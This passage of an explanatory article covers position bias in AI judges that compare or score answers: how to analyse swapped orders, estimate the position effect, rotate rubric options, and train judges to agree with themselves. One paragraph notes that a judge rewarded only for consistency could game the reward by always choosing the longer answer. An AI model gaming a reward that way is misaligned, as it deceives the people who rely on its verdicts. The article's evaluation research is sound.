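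Discarding the conflicts errs the other way, overstating X's lead. X wins 27 of the remaining 39 questions, or odds of 2.25 to 1, which is the square of the true 1.5. The odds are squared because X has to win in both orders to be counted. Taking the square root recovers 1.5, but only because the judge's preference is the same on every question.

Averaging the log-odds works on each question separately, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities and is unreliable when they are close to 0% or 100%. For a simple win rate, scoring conflicts as half a win is reasonable as long as readers know that it understates the gap. The order term is more necessary in a ranking that combines several judges, because the gap shrinks by different amounts for different judges.

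### What the second order costs

A researcher who can afford N runs could judge N pairs once or N/2 pairs twice. Score each verdict 1 if X wins and 0 if Y wins. Let s be the variance of one verdict when both the pair and the order are random, and let c be the correlation between the two verdicts on the same pair. With one random order, the variance of the win rate is

s/N

With both orders, the mean of the two verdicts on a pair has variance (s + s + 2cs)/4, or s(1 + c)/2. Averaging over N/2 pairs gives

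s(1 + c)/N

Running both orders is therefore more precise only if c is negative. If c is positive, the second verdict partly repeats the first, and judging a new pair would be more informative.

The share of pairs on which the verdict changes, D, determines the correlation:

c = 1 − D/(2s)

For evenly matched models, s is ¼, so c is negative only if the judge reverses itself on more than half of the pairs. The judge in the example does so on 61%, which makes c about −0.25. With 200 runs, the standard error of X's win rate is 3.5 percentage points if the order is random and 3.0 if each pair is run in both orders.

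Better judges change their verdicts less often when the order is swapped. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with 70 billion parameters and tested it on pairs in which one answer was known to be correct. It chose correctly on 72.9% of the pairs in one order, 72.3% in the other, and 61.2% in both. The same formula, applied to right and wrong verdicts, gives a c of about 0.43. Judging half as many pairs in both orders, instead of all of them in one order, would raise the variance of its measured accuracy by 43%.

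Even a negative c is a weak reason to run both orders. In the example, the gain comes entirely from removing chance imbalances in how often X is first. A researcher can remove these without a second run by putting X first on exactly half of the pairs, chosen at random, which also gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Running both orders does better than this only if, roughly, the position effect varies more between pairs than the judge's preference does.

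The calculation treats new pairs as free. If producing a pair of answers costs g times as much as one verdict, both orders are more precise than random single orders for the same money when

c < g/(2 + g)

If a pair costs the same as a verdict, the limit is 1/3, and if it costs four times as much, the limit is 2/3. The second verdict is therefore probably worth collecting on a benchmark where models carry out long tasks. If no more pairs are available, adding the second order never makes the result less precise, though it doubles the number of runs.

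Judging pairs in both orders always helps with diagnosis, whatever the value of c. A sensible compromise is to judge every pair once in a balanced design, then judge a random sample again with the sides swapped. With 200 swapped pairs and a consistency of 85%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem.

### Estimating the position effect without repeating a pair

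Even a design that never repeats a pair can reveal a constant position effect. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, each time with the first-named answer in the first slot. If their scores are x, y and z, the log-odds that the first answer wins are

X first, Y second: (x − y) + b

Y first, Z second: (y − z) + b

Z first, X second: (z − x) + b

Adding the three log-odds cancels every score and leaves 3b. For example, log-odds of 1.6, 1.6 and 0.1 add up to 3.3, so b is 1.1. Subtracting b from each leaves preferences of 0.5 for X over Y, 0.5 for Y over Z and 1 for X over Z.

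Cai and colleagues proved a general rule for when this works, called the cycle criterion. Each answer is drawn as a point and each comparison as a line between two points, and the lines must connect all the points. The total for a closed loop is found by following it and counting +1 for each line if the answer being left was in the first slot and −1 if it was in the second. The comparisons determine b if at least one loop has a nonzero total. If every loop adds up to zero, b can't be determined, however much data is collected.

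Every triangle passes, because three numbers that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. An ordinary swap is a loop of two comparisons with a total of 2. But if a researcher compares new models only with old ones and always puts the new model first, the numbers around every loop alternate between +1 and −1 and add up to zero. A judge that favours the first slot then produces the same verdicts as a judge with no position effect would if the new models were better. A mass comparator has the same problem if each weight always stays in the same position.

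Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The triangle has three readings and three unknowns (two differences between scores, and b), so there is no spare reading to test the model. If the judge really preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, this cycle would appear in the estimate of b as a position effect. Running both orders would distinguish the two, since a real preference stays with the answer when the slots change.

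### The test with 21 judges

Cai and colleagues collected 410,164 judgments from 21 judges (18 open models and three commercial ones). The answers came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, three collections with human verdicts. Because the judges compared every pair in both orders, the researchers could delete some of the swapped comparisons and see how much worse the results became.

They ran this test on the five judges that reversed themselves most often. They kept all the comparisons in one order and only 5% of the swapped copies, then used some human verdicts (300, 80 and 60 for the three collections) to adjust the judges' scores towards human preferences. They then measured how well the scores predicted other human verdicts. When the model included a term for order, its predictions stayed about as good as with balanced orders on all three collections. Predictions from a model that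 ignored order and pooled the judges became markedly worse.

The researchers then added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, whatever it was. This further damaged the pooled model and also damaged a version of DIAL without the order term. The versions with the term again remained stable.

On Chatbot Arena, the researchers also reduced the share of swapped copies to zero. The order term could still work there because the data covered 189 of the 190 possible pairs of models, which form many triangles. But these scores rate models across thousands of questions, so the result doesn't mean that a researcher can correct a single verdict without swapping the answers.

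Simulations tested what happens when b varies from pair to pair but the fitted model assumes it is constant. With no variation, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the true one. With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, a large variation, the correlation fell to 0.93. Using only the 800 simulated human comparisons gave 0.89. However, within each simulated pair, the bonus for coming first was the same for both answers. The simulations therefore did not test a bonus that only long answers receive, which swapping would not remove either.

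The order term also doesn't cover ties, since it applies only to choices of one answer over the other. Cai and colleagues therefore left out the 7% of judgments that were ties, and they excluded a 22nd judge because it called a tie more than half the time. Their conclusions were similar when they counted ties as half a win. But a judge may call ties more often in one order than in the other, and dropping ties discards that evidence.

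### More than two positions

Two answers have only two possible orders, but the number of orders grows quickly as the list gets longer. Moving the first item to the end after each run, until every item has been in every position, takes fewer runs than trying every order. Adding the rotations of the reversed list also ensures that, in every pair, each item comes before the other equally often.

| Items in the list | All orders | Rotations | Rotations and reversed rotations |
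|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 9 | 18 |

These subsets cancel an effect that depends only on position, but not every effect of context, because items that start out next to each other stay neighbours in nearly every rotation. If a judge rates an answer more harshly right after an excellent one, rotating the list may leave much of that error in place.

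### The order of options in a rubric

A judge that scores a single answer has no second answer to swap, but its prompt can still contain a list, often a rubric that describes what an answer must do to earn each score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether six open models favour particular places in that list. They rotated a five-point scale and its reverse so that each score appeared twice in each place. A judge with no position effect would then choose each place 20% of the time.

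On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral, choosing the last 21.1% of the time and the first 20.3%. Telling the judges to ignore the order almost didn't change the average strength of the position effect. Adding two worked reference examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

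Averaging scores over ten balanced orders brought them significantly closer to human ratings than running one fixed order ten times in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and collection. Ten random orders did about as well, so exact balance mattered little. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8%. So for most purposes, three to five different orders seem a better use of runs than ten.

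The choice of order also affected which answer won. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt by their average scores, once with the fixed order and once with the balanced ones. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which was the least biased judge and had almost no bias on average, the top answer changed on 21%, 36% and 38% of prompts in the three collections.

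These reversals may overstate how often the judge's assessment of quality changes. With a fixed order and no randomness, a judge returns nearly the same whole number on every run, so several answers can share the top score. Averaging over ten orders produces fractional scores, which break such ties. Whatever the cause of the reversals, a system that keeps only the best answer would often keep a different one after averaging.

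If a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of a judge and a criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Rotating the score options doesn't correct this, so the criteria also need to be rotated or scored in separate prompts.

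### Training judges to agree with themselves

Running several orders corrects a judge's results without changing the judge. Whitehouse and colleagues instead tried to remove the position effect through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many judgments and learns from a numerical reward. They used 22,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was deliberately made worse or was known to be wrong. In one version, the judge earned a reward only if it chose the better answer in both orders.

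The table shows results for the small judge, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs with a known correct answer. The last three columns follow from its accuracy in each order and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders.

| Training | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
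| Each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

The stricter reward made the judge much more consistent but no more accurate. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, it raised the share of pairs judged correctly both times by 4.8 percentage points and the share judged wrongly both times by 5.8. The result was better on JudgeBench, a smaller set of 350 difficult pairs, where the share judged correctly both times rose by 3.4 points and the share judged wrongly both times rose by 1.0.

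This happened even though the reward required correct verdicts. A reward for agreement alone would be riskier, since a judge could earn it by always choosing the longer answer. Training also makes the swap test less informative, because a judge that has learned to give the same verdict in both orders will pass whether or not its verdicts have improved. Checking for improvement therefore requires pairs with trusted labels.

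Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges to score each answer separately, which removes the order. The small version scored the correct answer higher on 53.8% of the pairs and tied the two on 9.4%. If a tie counts as half, separate scoring reaches 58.5%, almost the same as the comparing judge's average of 58.3%. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that separate scoring did better because they compared the 53.8% with the 43.9% of pairs that the comparing judge got right in both orders. That measure gives no credit for a tie or for a pair judged correctly in only one order. The advantage of separate scoring is that it gives a tie when it can't separate two answers, whereas the comparing judge gives a verdict that depends on their order.

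In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in three stages. The first taught it to follow a rubric. In the second, it saw two judgments of the same pair and learned to prefer the one that didn't change with the answers' order, length or formatting. The third rewarded it when the scores it gave answers separately agreed with its direct comparisons, which is different from reaching the same verdict in both orders.

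Leaving out the second stage lowered the judge's agreement with human verdicts from 76.8% to 75.7%, and its agreement with the reference verdicts on the researchers' own benchmark from 71.5% to 68.2%. These drops suggest that the stage helps, but they don't isolate the effect of answer order, because the stage targets several biases at once. The preferred judgments also came from a stronger AI judge, so FairJudge could learn that judge's mistakes along with its consistency.

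### When to repeat the check

Changing only the prompt can reverse which position a judge favors. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, from the documentation of pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of writing, reports a 2025 experiment with five prompts and all 190 pairs of 20 short texts. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published shares, assuming every run returned a verdict.

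| Prompt | Consistent | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 87.4% | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 88.4% | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 93.2% | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 81.1% | 15 | 21 |

All five prompts included a warning against relying on order. The second also included an instruction for the judge to imagine shuffling the texts, yet all 24 reversals with that prompt favoured the first slot. With the third prompt, 20 of 22 reversals favoured the second slot.

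The right way to test for a lean is to compare the last two columns. If neither slot had an advantage and the pairs were independent, a split of 24 to 0 would occur about once in 8 million trials. The original analysis counted all 380 verdicts separately and gave a probability of 1.6%. This greatly understated the evidence because a consistent pair contributes one win to each slot, which adds to the count but provides no information about position. The current version of the package uses the paired comparison. Its documentation warns that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no position effect, and that pairs sharing the same texts aren't fully independent.

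Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.1's average consistency over the five prompts from 88% to 84% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 90% to 92%. These differences are small and come from one experiment, but they are no reason to assume that more reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to order.

A researcher should therefore repeat the swap test after any change to the model, its settings, the prompt or the kind of task. As with a mass comparator, an occasional check is also worthwhile when nothing seems to have changed, because a company can update a model it offers online. It helps to keep the raw verdicts from both orders each time. pairwiseLLM's developers kept only summary figures from their 2025 experiment, so they could not rerun the improved test on the original judgments.
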